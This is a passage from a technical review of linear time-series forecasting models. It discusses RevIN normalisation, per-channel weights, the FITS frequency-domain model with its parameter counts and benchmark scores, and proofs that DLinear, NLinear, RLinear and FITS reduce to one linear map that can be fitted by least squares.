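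On noisy data, some of the mixtures forecast better than others. If each reading carries independent noise of variance s², copying one old value gives an expected squared error of 2s², because the copy and the target are both noisy. Averaging m cycles gives (1 + 1/m)s², or 1.33s² for three cycles. A window of 336 hours holds fourteen daily cycles, so averaging all of them gives 1.07s². This helps explain why linear models beat the seasonal naive forecast so clearly on periodic data and why they improve with longer windows.

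Li and colleagues extend the result to cycles that change by a fixed rule, x(t) = a·x(t−p) + c. If each cycle is double the last, the weight on the latest cycle should be 2 for the first future cycle and 4 for the one after. Their formula uses the same power of a for the whole horizon, so it is correct only for the first future cycle. The result still holds because the linear layer has separate weights for each future step.

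### Trends

Real series also drift. For a cycle of length p plus a trend that moves by at most K per step, Li and colleagues show that some linear map has an error of at most K(p + j) at step j. The map again copies an earlier value. Because the cycle repeats exactly, the only error is the trend's movement between the copied step and the target, which are at most p + j steps apart. On hourly data with a daily cycle and a steady drift of 0.001 standard deviations per hour, the bound at step 720 is 0.744 standard deviations. The copied value is 720 steps old, so the actual error is 0.72.

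The bound is pessimistic because copying is a poor way to handle a trend. A linear map can continue a straight line exactly, for example by adding j times the last increase to the last value. Yet when Li and colleagues trained a linear layer on simulated straight lines, it forecast them badly, with or without a constant term. They suggest that gradient descent is the cause, because it updates the weights and the constant from the same error, so they cannot change separately.

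If the weights sum to 0.99 instead of 1 after training, the error is small while the series is near zero but reaches a full unit when the level is 100. RevIN prevents this by fixing the sum at 1.

RevIN also makes different trends look alike. The windows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 have standard deviations of 2 and 10, and both become −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5. If the linear layer has learned to output 2 for the next step, reversing the normalisation gives forecasts of 8 and 40, which continue both lines correctly. Every window from a straight line that rises throughout the dataset becomes the same short ramp, so the model repeatedly gets the same forecasting problem, much as it does with a cycle.

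Reversing the normalisation afterwards is essential. On a simulated trend with two channels, Li and colleagues found that RevIN plus a linear layer fitted well. Layer normalisation, which rescales the input but does not restore the level afterwards, gave forecasts close to zero, and batch normalisation did worse than no normalisation. DLinear's split into trend and remainder did not help either, because the trend part still goes through an ordinary linear layer.

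### Channels that need different weights

RLinear does worse than RMLP and PatchTST on Weather and Electricity, the two datasets with the most channels in the comparison. At H = 96, its error was 0.175 on Weather, against 0.149 for RMLP and 0.155 for PatchTST, and 0.140 on Electricity, against 0.129 and 0.133. Li and colleagues attribute this to the shared layer, which has to serve channels with different periods. In a simulation with three such channels, RLinear failed to follow the curves, while RMLP and a version of RLinear with per-channel weights both succeeded. RLinear had no difficulty with two channels, whatever the difference in their periods. The error grew as they added channels and fell as they lengthened the window.

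Li and colleagues prove that one linear map can serve all the channels if the window covers the least common multiple of their periods. That condition is stricter than necessary. For two channels with periods p and q, this rule forecasts the next step of both:

$$\hat{x}_t = x_{t-p}+x_{t-q}-x_{t-p-q}$$

In the channel with period p, the first term is the correct forecast and the other two cancel. In the channel with period q, the second term is correct and the first and third cancel. With periods 2 and 3, the window 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 gives 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, and the window 2, 7, 4, 2, 7 gives 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. Both forecasts are correct, and the rule uses five past steps, where the least common multiple of the periods is six. For periods of 24 and 30, it needs 54 steps instead of 120.

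The rule amplifies noise because each forecast combines three noisy values. Its expected squared error is 4s², compared with 2s² for copying one value. Extending the rule to a third period takes seven values and doubles the error again. A longer window reduces the error by allowing averaging. These effects may explain why RLinear coped with two channels, struggled with many and improved with longer windows. Li and colleagues themselves point to the difficulty of training a large matrix that should consist mostly of zeros.

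Giving each channel its own layer removes the conflict.

| Dataset | Weights | H = 96 | H = 192 | H = 336 | H = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | shared | 0.175 | 0.218 | 0.265 | 0.329 |
| Weather | per channel | 0.146 | 0.189 | 0.241 | 0.314 |
| Electricity | shared | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.209 |
| Electricity | per channel | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.166 | 0.202 |

On Weather, the per-channel model is slightly better than RMLP and PatchTST at every horizon. But at L = H = 336 it has 2.4 million parameters on Weather and 36 million on Electricity, up from 113,000, and the gain on Electricity is only 3 to 4%. The extra weights can also hurt accuracy when there is little data, as on ETTh1, where the per-channel model and RMLP did worse with longer windows.

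Different periods are probably not the whole explanation for the real datasets, because nearly all of Weather's cyclic channels have a daily period and electricity customers share daily and weekly periods. Channels also differ in how closely they follow the cycle. Solar radiation drops to zero every night, while air pressure mostly stays near its latest value, so the best weights for one work poorly for the other.

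*Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (Yu, Jiang and Yang, 2026) trains shared weights first and then fine-tunes a copy for each channel. With a small MLP and a 96-step window, the fine-tuning cut the average MSE from 0.263 to 0.246 on Weather and from 0.187 to 0.174 on Electricity. With DLinear, it cut the MSE on Weather from 0.271 to 0.247 but raised it on ETTm2 from 0.313 to 0.479. Per-channel weights are therefore a poor default, though they are worth testing on a validation set.

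### One mean and one deviation for the whole horizon

RevIN denormalises every forecast step with the mean and standard deviation of the look-back window. If the window is unusual, or the series later moves to another level, those statistics are wrong for some or all of the horizon.

Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, tested this on DLinear. On a version of Electricity with extreme outliers, adding RevIN raised the MSE at H = 96 from 13.3 to 104.0 (on a different scale from the usual 0.14). Replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and a median-based measure of spread lowered the error to 12.9. On Exchange at H = 720, RevIN raised the error from 0.346 to 0.842, and the median version still gave 0.797, because a robust estimate of the old level doesn't help when the level changes. The Exchange result may not be typical, since Baig and Gillani measured a much smaller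 gap, with 0.836 for RLinear and 0.801 for DLinear.

Fu and Yang also tried to choose the normalisation automatically, using RevIN on datasets with frequent abrupt changes and a robust version on the rest. This rule performed badly. They measured frequent abrupt changes in Electricity, so the rule chose RevIN for a dataset on which RevIN had failed.

RevIN also discards the level, which is sometimes informative. Berthelier and colleagues give the example of a signal with a ceiling, where two windows can have the same shape but only one is about to hit the limit. After normalisation, a model cannot tell them apart. Similarly, even if a series always returns to 20, RLinear has to forecast 30 after a flat window at 30.

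Yu and colleagues therefore remove only part of the statistics. They subtract αμ and divide by σ to the power α, so that α = 1 is RevIN and α = 0 is no normalisation. On Exchange, the average MSE was 0.355 with RevIN, 0.298 without normalisation and 0.246 at α = 0.95. On Weather, α = 0.99 gave 0.258, compared with 0.271 for RevIN. But on ETTm2, α = 0.95 gave 0.357, worse than both RevIN (0.286) and no normalisation (0.308). These are test scores from one random seed. A forecaster would have to choose α on validation data and might not find the best value.

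Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*, normalise with a function that is nearly linear for ordinary values and logarithmic for large ones. It compresses spikes, which subtraction and division alone cannot do. When they trained the function's shape parameters together with the forecaster, the parameters moved back towards plain RevIN within a few epochs, so they chose the values by a search on validation data instead. NoRIN beat RevIN by a statistically significant margin across six models, five datasets and three horizons.

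Baig and Gillani's FreqLite restores each forecast step with its own learned scale and shift. It also adds a drift term, which is the mean of the window's second half minus the mean of its first half, multiplied by a learned number for that step. A learned gate between 0 and 1 controls all three corrections, and at 0 the method is the same as RevIN. FreqLite also splits the normalised window into low and high frequencies and gives each part its own linear layer, which makes it twice the size of RLinear.

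For the window 1, 1, 3, 3 the drift is 2. With a gate of 0.5 and a learned number of 0.1, the correction raises the earlier forecast of 2.7 by 0.1, to 2.8. RLinear can produce the same forecast for this and every other window by changing its four weights from 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 to −0.025, 0.225, 0.275, 0.525. It can reproduce the other corrections in the same way, because it has separate weights and a separate constant for each future step. The frequency split, like DLinear's trend split, adds nothing to what the model can express, so FreqLite can represent only forecasts that RLinear can.

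The measured gains are correspondingly small. FreqLite scored an average of 0.3244 over five datasets and four horizons at L = 336, and RLinear scored 0.3273. The difference is consistent enough across datasets and seeds to be statistically significant, but it came from the frequency split. Replacing the new normalisation with RevIN left the error unchanged on the subset that Baig and Gillani used to test each component. On ILI, an influenza series with strong level shifts, the normalisation alone cut the error by 0.4 to 0.7% and the full model cut it by 3 to 5%. FreqLite's 10% lead over PatchTST means little, because the comparison used a reduced PatchTST that scored 0.552 on ETTh1 at H = 336, where Li and colleagues got 0.431. FreqLite's small lead over RLinear must come from training, where two layers that receive different frequencies follow a different path under gradient descent and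 can stop at slightly better weights.

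## FITS: forecasting in the frequency domain with about 10,000 parameters

On periodic data, much of a linear map's weight matrix repeats a simple striped pattern, so fewer parameters should be enough to produce the same forecast. Xu, Zeng and Xu (2023) tried to achieve this with FITS (Frequency Interpolation Time Series analysis baseline) by working with the frequencies of the series. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024. Its second author, Ailing Zeng, had also led the work on DLinear. FITS represents the look-back window as a sum of waves, discards the fast ones and learns weights that act on the rest.

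### A window as a sum of waves

Any window of N values is a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N/2 cycles within it. The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each wave the window contains. For the wave with k cycles, it computes the coefficient

$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Each coefficient is a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow on a flat surface. The arrow's length is proportional to the wave's height, and its direction gives the point in the cycle where the wave starts. A window of N real numbers has N/2 + 1 coefficients, from which the inverse transform recovers the original values exactly.

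The window 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 is a single wave with two cycles in eight steps. Its coefficient X₂ is 4 and the other four are 0.

Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies the lengths of their arrows and adds their angles. If a model multiplies X₂ by a number with length 0.5 and angle −90°, the wave becomes half as tall and starts a quarter of a cycle later. The cycle is four steps long, so the delay is one step, and the inverse transform gives 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5. One complex weight can therefore rescale a wave and shift it in time. A delay of τ steps multiplies X_k by $e^{-2\pi i k\tau/N}$, so the same delay turns the arrows of fast waves further than those of slow ones.

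### From window to forecast

FITS begins with RevIN, without the learned scale and shift. Subtracting the mean sets X₀, the sum of the values, to zero. Without this step, X₀ would be much larger than the other coefficients whenever a series has a large mean.

The model then transforms the window to the frequency domain and keeps only the k lowest frequencies. Xu and colleagues call this step a low-pass filter and its limit the cutoff frequency. They argue that the discarded high frequencies are mostly noise.

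A single layer of complex weights follows. Its output describes a longer window of L + H steps, which covers both the past and the future. A wave with two cycles in eight steps completes four cycles in sixteen, so with L = H = 8 the information in X₂ has to move to position 4 of the new spectrum. The number of frequencies grows in the same proportion, from k to k′:

$$k'=\left\lfloor k\,\frac{L+H}{L}\right\rfloor,\qquad Z_j=\frac{L+H}{L}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{k}W_{jm}X_m+b_j\right),\quad j=1,\dots,k'$$

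The factor in front compensates for each coefficient being a sum over more time steps. The example wave has a coefficient of 4 over eight steps and 8 over sixteen.

Positions 1, 3 and 5 of the longer spectrum belong to waves that complete 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 cycles in the original window. The shorter spectrum has no coefficients for these waves, so the layer estimates the missing coefficients from the available ones, which is why the model's name includes the word "interpolation". Each output is therefore a weighted sum of all k inputs.

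FITS fills the remaining high frequencies with zeros, applies the inverse transform to get L + H values, and restores the window's mean and standard deviation. The last H values are the forecast. In the example, a weight of 1 from position 2 to position 4 produces the original eight values followed by a forecast of 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. More generally, if L = H and the layer moves each coefficient to double its position, the forecast is a smoothed copy of the whole window, which training then improves on.

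The loss is the MSE on the time steps. Xu and colleagues computed it either on the forecast alone or on all L + H values, which also trains the model to reproduce its input. The choice usually matters little. On ETTh2 with a 90-step window and H = 96, including the input in the loss lowered the error from 0.294 to 0.291, and on ETTh1 it sometimes raised the error slightly. But a model with few weights can use too many of them to reproduce the input. On Traffic with a 360-step window, H = 720 and a low cutoff, including the input raised the error from 0.501 to 0.588.

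### Complex and real parameter counts

The cutoff depends on the main cycle of the data. A daily cycle is rarely a pure wave, so it also contains waves with two, three or more cycles per day, called harmonics (the daily wave itself is the first). According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, the published code computes the cutoff from the window length L, the period T and a chosen number of harmonics h:

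$$k=\left(\left\lfloor \frac{L}{T}\right\rfloor+1\right)h+10$$

With L = H = 96, T = 24 and h = 2, this gives k = (4 + 1) × 2 + 10 = 20 input frequencies and 40 output frequencies. The layer has 20 × 40 = 800 weights and 40 constants, or 840 complex parameters. Each complex parameter consists of two real numbers, so the model has 1,680 real parameters. At L = H = 720, the model has 72 input and 144 output frequencies, which gives 10,512 complex parameters, or 21,024 real ones.

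The "about 10,000 parameters" in the paper's title are complex numbers, each made up of two real numbers. Other models' parameters are all real, so a fair comparison counts each FITS parameter twice. The two ways of counting account for some of the conflicting sizes that later papers report for FITS. At L = H = 720 and two harmonics, FITS is about 25 times smaller than a plain linear map, or 49 times if each complex parameter is counted once. In the usual 32-bit format, FITS takes 84 kilobytes and the linear map takes 2.1 megabytes. That saving could be decisive on the small microcontrollers in sensors, which Xu and colleagues have in mind.

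The saving in time is much smaller. Xu and colleagues measured several models on Electricity with a 96-step window and H = 720:

| Model | Parameters | MACs | Inference time | Time on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITS | 4,500–10,000 (complex) | 1.6–8.9 million | 0.6 ms | 2.55 ms |
| DLinear | 139,700 | 40 million | 0.4 ms | 3.05 ms |
| PatchTST | 1.5 million | 5.07 billion | 3.3 ms | not reported |

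FITS needs at most a quarter of DLinear's arithmetic, but it was slower in the main timing and only 16% faster on a CPU. At this scale, the Fourier transforms and moving data probably take longer than the multiplications. The lower MAC figure is also only about 5,000 per channel, roughly one per complex weight, although a complex multiplication takes four real ones.

### Scores on the benchmarks

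Xu and colleagues used validation data to choose the look-back window (90, 180, 360 or 720 steps) and the cutoff frequency, and averaged the results of five runs. They fixed a bug in the shared test code, then re-ran the competing models with those models' official scripts. FITS used a window of about 720 steps on all the datasets in the table below. DLinear's scripts use 336 steps, and PatchTST's scores mostly match those published for its 336-step version.

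| Dataset | H | FITS | PatchTST | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 96 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.174 |
| Weather | 720 | 0.307 | 0.321 | 0.332 |
| Electricity | 96 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.140 |
| Electricity | 720 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.204 |
| Traffic | 96 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.413 |
| Traffic | 720 | 0.448 | 0.457 | 0.466 |

FITS also led at every horizon on ETTh1, where it used a 360-step window. Its margin over the next best model grew from 0.003 at 96 steps (0.372 against 0.375) to 0.032 at 720 steps (0.424 against 0.456). It was also the best model on ETTh2 and ETTm2. On ETTm1, PatchTST was slightly better except at 720 steps. On Traffic, PatchTST beat FITS by 2 to 5% at the three shorter horizons.

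The results hold up in an independent replication. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (Eefsen, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) describes how four students at the Technical University of Denmark rewrote the model and trained it with the published settings. Nearly all their scores fell within 0.005 of the originals, and the largest gap was 0.010, on ETTh2 at H = 192.

The replication also showed that FITS won on Weather with separate weights for each channel, which it uses on no other dataset. With the 700-step window and cutoff of 75 that Xu and colleagues give, the model has 11,552 complex parameters per channel at H = 720, or about 243,000 for all 21 channels. At H = 96, RLinear with per-channel weights had already reached 0.146, while the plain linear map of Ait Yahia and colleagues, with shared weights and a 720-step window, scored 0.168. FITS's 0.143 is therefore probably due more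 to per-channel weights than to the frequency domain.

Most of FITS's lead over DLinear on Traffic and Electricity comes from its longer input window. With 360 steps, FITS had errors of 0.410 on Traffic and 0.140 on Electricity at H = 96, about the same as DLinear's 0.413 and 0.140 with 336 steps. Error drops most when the window becomes long enough to cover a full week. On Traffic at H = 96 with five harmonics, it fell from 0.686 with 90 hours of input to 0.457 with 180, 0.420 with 360 and 0.398 with 720.

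PatchTST also gains from a longer window. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce a comparison from the paper on PhaseFormer, a later model, in which every model read 720 steps. PatchTST beat FITS on five of the seven datasets, including Weather (0.223 against 0.241, averaged over the horizons) and Traffic (0.394 against 0.410). FITS was ahead on ETTh2 (0.334 against 0.344) and tied on ETTh1. FITS may not have had its best settings in this comparison, because its average of 0.285 on ETTm2 is far above the 0.249 that Xu and colleagues reported and the Danish replication confirmed.

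FITS's good scores on ETTh1 may be a side effect of how it trains. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* reports that FITS without its filter scored 0.428 on ETTh1 at H = 720, while RLinear scored 0.460, although the two models can represent the same forecasts. The paper attributes the gap to the constant terms. FITS learns them as frequency coefficients, and the inverse transform multiplies each change to them by roughly 1/√L, or 0.04 at L = 720. The constants therefore barely change during training, which limits overfitting on a small dataset.

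### What the frequency cutoff costs

FITS is small because its filter discards some frequencies. Without the filter, the layer at L = H = 720 would have about 261,000 complex or 522,000 real parameters, about as many as a plain linear map, and FITS would just be a plain linear map written in the frequency domain. The value of the design therefore depends on how much accuracy FITS loses by discarding those frequencies.

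Ait Yahia and colleagues tested this without training a network. They gave a linear forecaster only the first k frequencies of a 720-step window, let it map them freely to the horizon, and solved for the best weights by ridge regression. A day completes 30 cycles in 720 hours, so the daily harmonics lie at frequencies 30, 60, 90 and 120. These are the errors on ETTh1 at H = 720:

| Frequencies kept | Daily harmonics included | MSE |
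|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | none | 0.71 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.432 |
| all | all | 0.434 |

With 16 frequencies, the fastest remaining wave lasts 45 hours, so the forecaster cannot represent the daily cycle. Each daily harmonic added back sharpens the daily profile, and after four of them the remaining frequencies add nothing. On Weather and Exchange, 128 frequencies also came within 1% of the full map. On Electricity and Traffic the error was still 4 to 13% higher, presumably because rush hours and switching times cause more abrupt changes than those in electrical transformer loads. The test restricts only the input, whereas FITS also restricts its output to the same band, so its own losses could be larger.

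Xu and colleagues varied the cutoff in FITS itself. These are their results at L = H = 720, with the loss on the forecast only:

| Dataset | Harmonics | Complex parameters | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 2 | 10,512 | 0.380 |
| ETTh2 | 6 | 77,224 | 0.377 |
| ETTh1 | 2 | 10,512 | 0.450 |
| ETTh1 | 6 | 77,224 | 0.430 |
| Electricity | 4 | 36,180 | 0.218 |
| Electricity | 10 | 205,440 | 0.204 |
| Traffic | 3 | 21,424 | 0.488 |
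| Traffic | 10 | 205,440 | 0.449 |

The cutoff has only a minor effect on ETTh2, as Xu and colleagues report. A model with 10,512 complex parameters loses less than 1% of accuracy there and still beats PatchTST's score of 0.391. On Traffic, the same reduction lowers accuracy by about 9%. The Electricity and Traffic scores in the main comparison match those of the ten-harmonic models, which have 205,440 complex or 410,880 real parameters at H = 720, four fifths as many as a plain linear map. FITS is accurate with about 10,000 parameters on some datasets but needs many times more on others.

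Two later papers report that the filter reduces accuracy, though neither gives figures for the loss. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* found this in initial experiments and otherwise studies FITS without the filter. Kim, Hioka and Witbrock (2024), in *Neural Fourier Modelling*, found the full spectrum consistently better than a filtered one. The ETTh1 sweep shows that the loss can be zero, but none of the tests shows more than a trivial gain from removing fast waves. This is evidence against Xu and colleagues' suggestion that those waves are mostly noise that misleads the model, since removing such noise should lower the error.

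### Trends, random walks and short series

The Fourier transform treats a window as if it repeated forever. A rising line then drops suddenly where one copy ends and the next begins, and describing that drop takes fast waves. If the window is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and we keep only its average and the waves with one and two cycles, the last two values change from 7 and 8 to 7.9 and 6.5, so the line appears to turn down just where the forecast begins. The layer can correct some of this, because a steady rise also leaves a recognisable pattern in the slow waves.

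A similar problem affects cycles that do not fit the window. Eefsen and colleagues trained FITS on artificial waves with periods longer than its whole output. The energy of such a wave spreads over many frequencies (spectral leakage), and the model produced false ripples at the start and end of its output, which got worse as the period grew.

On real data without a short, stable cycle, Eefsen and colleagues found FITS weak:

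| Dataset | H | FITS | Repeat last value | NLinear | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 96 | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| Exchange | 720 | 0.951 | 0.823 | 1.033 | 0.643 |
| ILI | 24 | 2.497 | 6.587 | 1.683 | 2.215 |
| ILI | 60 | 2.421 | 5.893 | 1.819 | 2.368 |

The Exchange result is not specific to the frequency domain. FITS's error was between those of NLinear and DLinear, and *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* reports nearly the same error for RLinear (0.086 and 0.948). On the influenza series ILI, which has a yearly cycle, FITS did worse than both NLinear and DLinear, with errors 33 to 48% above NLinear's across the four horizons. On two long stock price series, FITS did worse than repeating the last price on one and better on the other.

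A very short window contains few frequencies for FITS to use; a 12-step window has six besides the mean. Xu and colleagues tested FITS on M4, a collection of yearly, quarterly and monthly series from many fields, using windows of 12 to 36 steps. On the yearly series, FITS had a percentage error of 14.00, better than DLinear's 16.96 but worse than TimesNet's 13.38. On the monthly series, it matched DLinear and was worse than TimesNet.

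Eefsen and colleagues tried to repair these weaknesses by making the model deeper. In one version, they added complex-valued layers with an activation function that sets small coefficients to zero and keeps the angle of the others. On ETTh1 at H = 96 with a 720-step window, this lowered the error from 0.381 to 0.369, and the difference held over ten random seeds. However, plain FITS reaches 0.372 on the same task with a 360-step window, so the extra layers mainly made up for a window that was too long. At H = 720, this version did worse than plain FITS at every depth and width.

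Running FITS first and then DLinear on its output lowered the error on Exchange at H = 336 from 0.331 to 0.276, better than the 0.306 from repeating the last value. At H = 720, the combination's error was 0.961, worse than FITS alone (0.913) and repeating the last value (0.813). Such hybrids seem worth trying at moderate horizons, but they cannot make a random walk predictable.

### Anomaly detection

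Xu and colleagues also used FITS to find faults in machine data. The model receives every fourth value of a 200-step window and reconstructs the rest, and a point counts as anomalous if its reconstruction error is large. With 2,600 complex parameters, FITS reached F1 scores (which balance missed anomalies against false alarms, up to a maximum of 100) of 99.95 on server data (SMD) and 98.9 on data from a water treatment plant. It did much worse on two sets of NASA spacecraft data, scoring 70.74 on SMAP, where the best model scored 96.69, and 78.12 on MSL, where the best scored 94.08. The MSL score is for the first channel only, and on all channels FITS scored 69.52. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many on/off signals in these datasets, which a sum of slow waves describes badly. The high scores need caution because the scoring credits a model with a whole anomalous stretch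 once it flags a single point in it. When Kim and colleagues ran FITS themselves, it scored 81.67 on SMD, similar to most of its competitors.

### Neural Fourier Modelling's critique

Kim and colleagues built a frequency model, NFM, to overcome what they see as the structural limits of FITS. They mainly object that FITS cannot use links between channels, that a linear model is too simple for large and complex datasets, and that FITS grows too fast with the window and horizon unless its filter discards information. They describe this growth as exponential, but it is quadratic, because the number of weights is the number of input frequencies times the number of output frequencies.

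NFM uses a small nonlinear network to generate a weight for each frequency, so its size does not depend on the window or the horizon. It has about 27,000 parameters in every forecasting test, while the FITS models that Kim and colleagues ran have roughly 200,000. Averaged over the four horizons, NFM had a lower MSE than FITS on Traffic (0.391 against 0.411) and Electricity (0.159 against 0.163). The two tied on ETTh1 and ETTm2, and FITS had the lower MSE on ETTh2 (0.334 against 0.356).

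These results support the objection about linearity on the larger datasets. They provide no evidence about links between channels, because NFM also forecast each channel separately in these tests. NFM's lead on Weather (0.227 against 0.241) depends on which version of FITS is used. The per-channel version of FITS from Xu and colleagues averages 0.218 there, but has about ten times as many parameters as NFM.

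Kim and colleagues also found that frequency-domain models lose less accuracy than plain linear maps when the sampling rate drops. They trained models on 15-minute data and tested them on windows that kept only every fourth reading. On ETTm1 at H = 96, the error rose by 42.5% for NLinear, 34.5% for PatchTST, 12.6% for FITS and 4.5% for NFM. A daily wave completes the same number of cycles in a week of data however often the sensor records it, so its coefficient stays in the same position and the learned weights still apply. FITS can accept the shorter input only because its filter keeps a fixed number of low frequencies, while NFM needs no filter.

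## Closed-form regression: why most linear forecasters are the same model

The papers on DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and FITS each attribute their model's accuracy to a different idea: a trend split, a subtraction, a normalisation, and a move to the frequency domain. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (William Toner and Luke Darlow, ICML 2024) proves that these ideas hardly change what a linear forecaster can compute. The proofs compare model classes, where a model's class is the set of forecasting functions it can produce with some choice of weights. Two models with the same class can therefore make exactly the same forecasts.

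### Collapsing the designs into one matrix

Write D for the matrix that computes DLinear's padded moving average, so that the trend is Dx and the seasonal remainder is x − Dx. With a weight matrix for each part and a constant b, the forecast is

$$\hat{y} = W_s(x - Dx) + W_t Dx + b = (W_s - W_sD + W_tD)\,x + b$$

The bracket on the right is a single matrix with H rows and L columns, so every DLinear model is a plain linear map. Every linear map with matrix W is also a DLinear model, because the two terms containing D cancel when both DLinear matrices equal W.

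For example, suppose that for some future step DLinear's seasonal layer has a weight of 1 on the last remainder value, its trend layer has a weight of 0.4 on the last trend value, and all other weights are zero. With a three-step moving average, the window 3, 6, 9 has the trend 4, 6, 8 and the remainder −1, 0, 1, so the forecast is 1 + 3.2 = 4.2. A single row of weights 0, −0.2, 0.6 also gives −1.2 + 5.4 = 4.2, and it produces the same forecast as DLinear for any three-step window.

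FITS without its frequency filter is also a linear map, because the Fourier transforms and the layer of complex weights are all linear. Toner and Darlow prove that it can represent every linear map when L ≥ H − 2. For each input frequency, an unrestricted linear map has H free numbers, one for each future step. FITS has to produce those numbers from its (L + H)/2 + 1 output frequencies, so it needs (L + H)/2 + 1 ≥ H, which simplifies to L ≥ H − 2.

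Not every setting in the FITS paper satisfies the condition, although they say that all do. On ETTh1, Xu and colleagues used a 360-step window at all horizons. At H = 720, this window gives 541 output frequencies for 720 future steps, so the FITS model is a restricted linear map even before the filter removes any frequencies.

NLinear subtracts the window's last value before applying its weight matrix, so the matrix's weight on the last step always multiplies zero. It then adds the value back, which makes the whole model a plain linear map. In that map, the last value's weight is 1 minus the sum of the others, so each row of weights sums to 1. The NLinear weights 0.5, 0, 0, 0 from the earlier example become 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, and the window 20, 22, 21, 24 again gives 22. Conversely, any matrix whose rows sum to 1 can be written as an NLinear model.

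RLinear has the same restriction on its rows, and it multiplies the constant by the window's standard deviation σ. DLinear and FITS belong to the same model class as RLinear when they normalise each window, as FITS usually does.

| Forecast | Restriction on W | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wx + b | none | Linear, DLinear, FITS without normalisation |
| Wx + b | rows sum to 1 | NLinear |
| Wx + σb | rows sum to 1 | RLinear, DLinear and FITS with window normalisation |

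NLinear and RLinear differ only in the constant. The table assumes that FITS has no filter and a long enough window.

### Fitting the weights by formula

The mean squared error of a linear model is a convex, bowl-shaped function of its weights, with a single minimum if the training windows are varied enough. Models in the same class therefore have the same best solution on the training data, and gradient descent should bring them all to it given enough time.

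Least squares finds that solution without gradient descent. Put the N training windows in the rows of a matrix X, with an extra column of ones for the constant, and put the targets in the rows of Y. The weights are then

$$W^{\top} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares (OLS). A positive λ gives ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero (most implementations don't penalize the constant). For example, with a window of one step, no constant, and the training pairs 1 → 1 and 2 → 3, XᵀX is 1 + 4 = 5 and XᵀY is 1 + 6 = 7, so the OLS weight is 7/5 = 1.4. A penalty of λ = 2 lowers it to 7/(5 + 2) = 1.

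The formula also fits the restricted classes. For NLinear's class, Toner and Darlow subtract each window's mean from both the window and its target before solving. For RLinear's class, they do the same and add the window's standard deviation as an extra input column.

The main drawback of the closed-form fit is its memory use. When all 862 channels of the Traffic dataset share one matrix, there are nearly ten million training windows of 720 steps. On Traffic and Electricity, fitting to a random sample of the windows instead of all of them made a negligible difference.

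### Trained models against the formula

To check the theory, Toner and Darlow trained RLinear, NLinear and window-normalised versions of DLinear and FITS on ETTh1 for 50 epochs, with L = 720 and H = 336. They then recovered the single matrix inside each trained model by feeding the model test inputs that each isolate one column. The four matrices were nearly identical to each other and to the OLS solution. Over a longer run of 350 epochs, all four moved steadily towards that solution, though at different speeds. FITS ended up with different constants because its frequency coefficients learned slowly.

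They also compared accuracy on the eight usual datasets at four horizons, again with 720 past steps and at least three random seeds. The formula-fitted models came out ahead in 23 of the 32 settings, or 72%. These are the errors at H = 720:

| Dataset | OLS | Linear | DLinear | OLS, normalised | RLinear | FITS, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.522 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.428 |
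| ETTh2 | 0.900 | 0.619 | 0.664 | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.377 |
| ETTm1 | 0.413 | 0.426 | 0.422 | 0.415 | 0.421 | 0.417 |
| ETTm2 | 0.415 | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.350 |
| Weather | 0.304 | 0.310 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.309 | 0.307 |
| Electricity | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| Traffic | 0.450 | 0.451 | 0.450 | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| Exchange | 1.392 | 0.717 | 0.929 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.965 |

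Most of the gaps behind the 72% are in the third decimal, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The near-ties are the more useful result. At H = 96, all nine models in the study scored 0.133 or 0.134 on Electricity and between 0.385 and 0.387 on Traffic. FITS's lead over DLinear on Traffic disappears when every model uses 720 steps.

The models without normalisation behave differently on the small datasets whose levels drift. On ETTh2, OLS had an error of 0.900 and the trained Linear model 0.619, because the formula minimises the training error exactly, while early stopping ends training before that minimum. Toner and Darlow call the benefit of early stopping negligible, which is fair for the normalised models but not for these. The restriction on the rows mattered more than the training method, cutting the OLS error on ETTh2 from 0.900 to 0.380.

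Fitting by formula is also faster. OLS on a CPU took 4 seconds on ETTh1 at H = 96, while on a GPU DLinear took 19 seconds and FITS 149. On Weather at H = 720, OLS took 60 seconds, DLinear 1,575 and FITS 708. The one exception was ETTm1 at H = 720, where FITS stopped after 14 seconds and OLS needed 17.

### What the equivalence settles

If one linear design beats another from the same class, the cause must be the look-back length, the stopping rule, the weight penalty, or whether channels share a weight matrix. Most published comparisons of linear models changed several of these at once, so they are weak evidence that the design itself made the difference.

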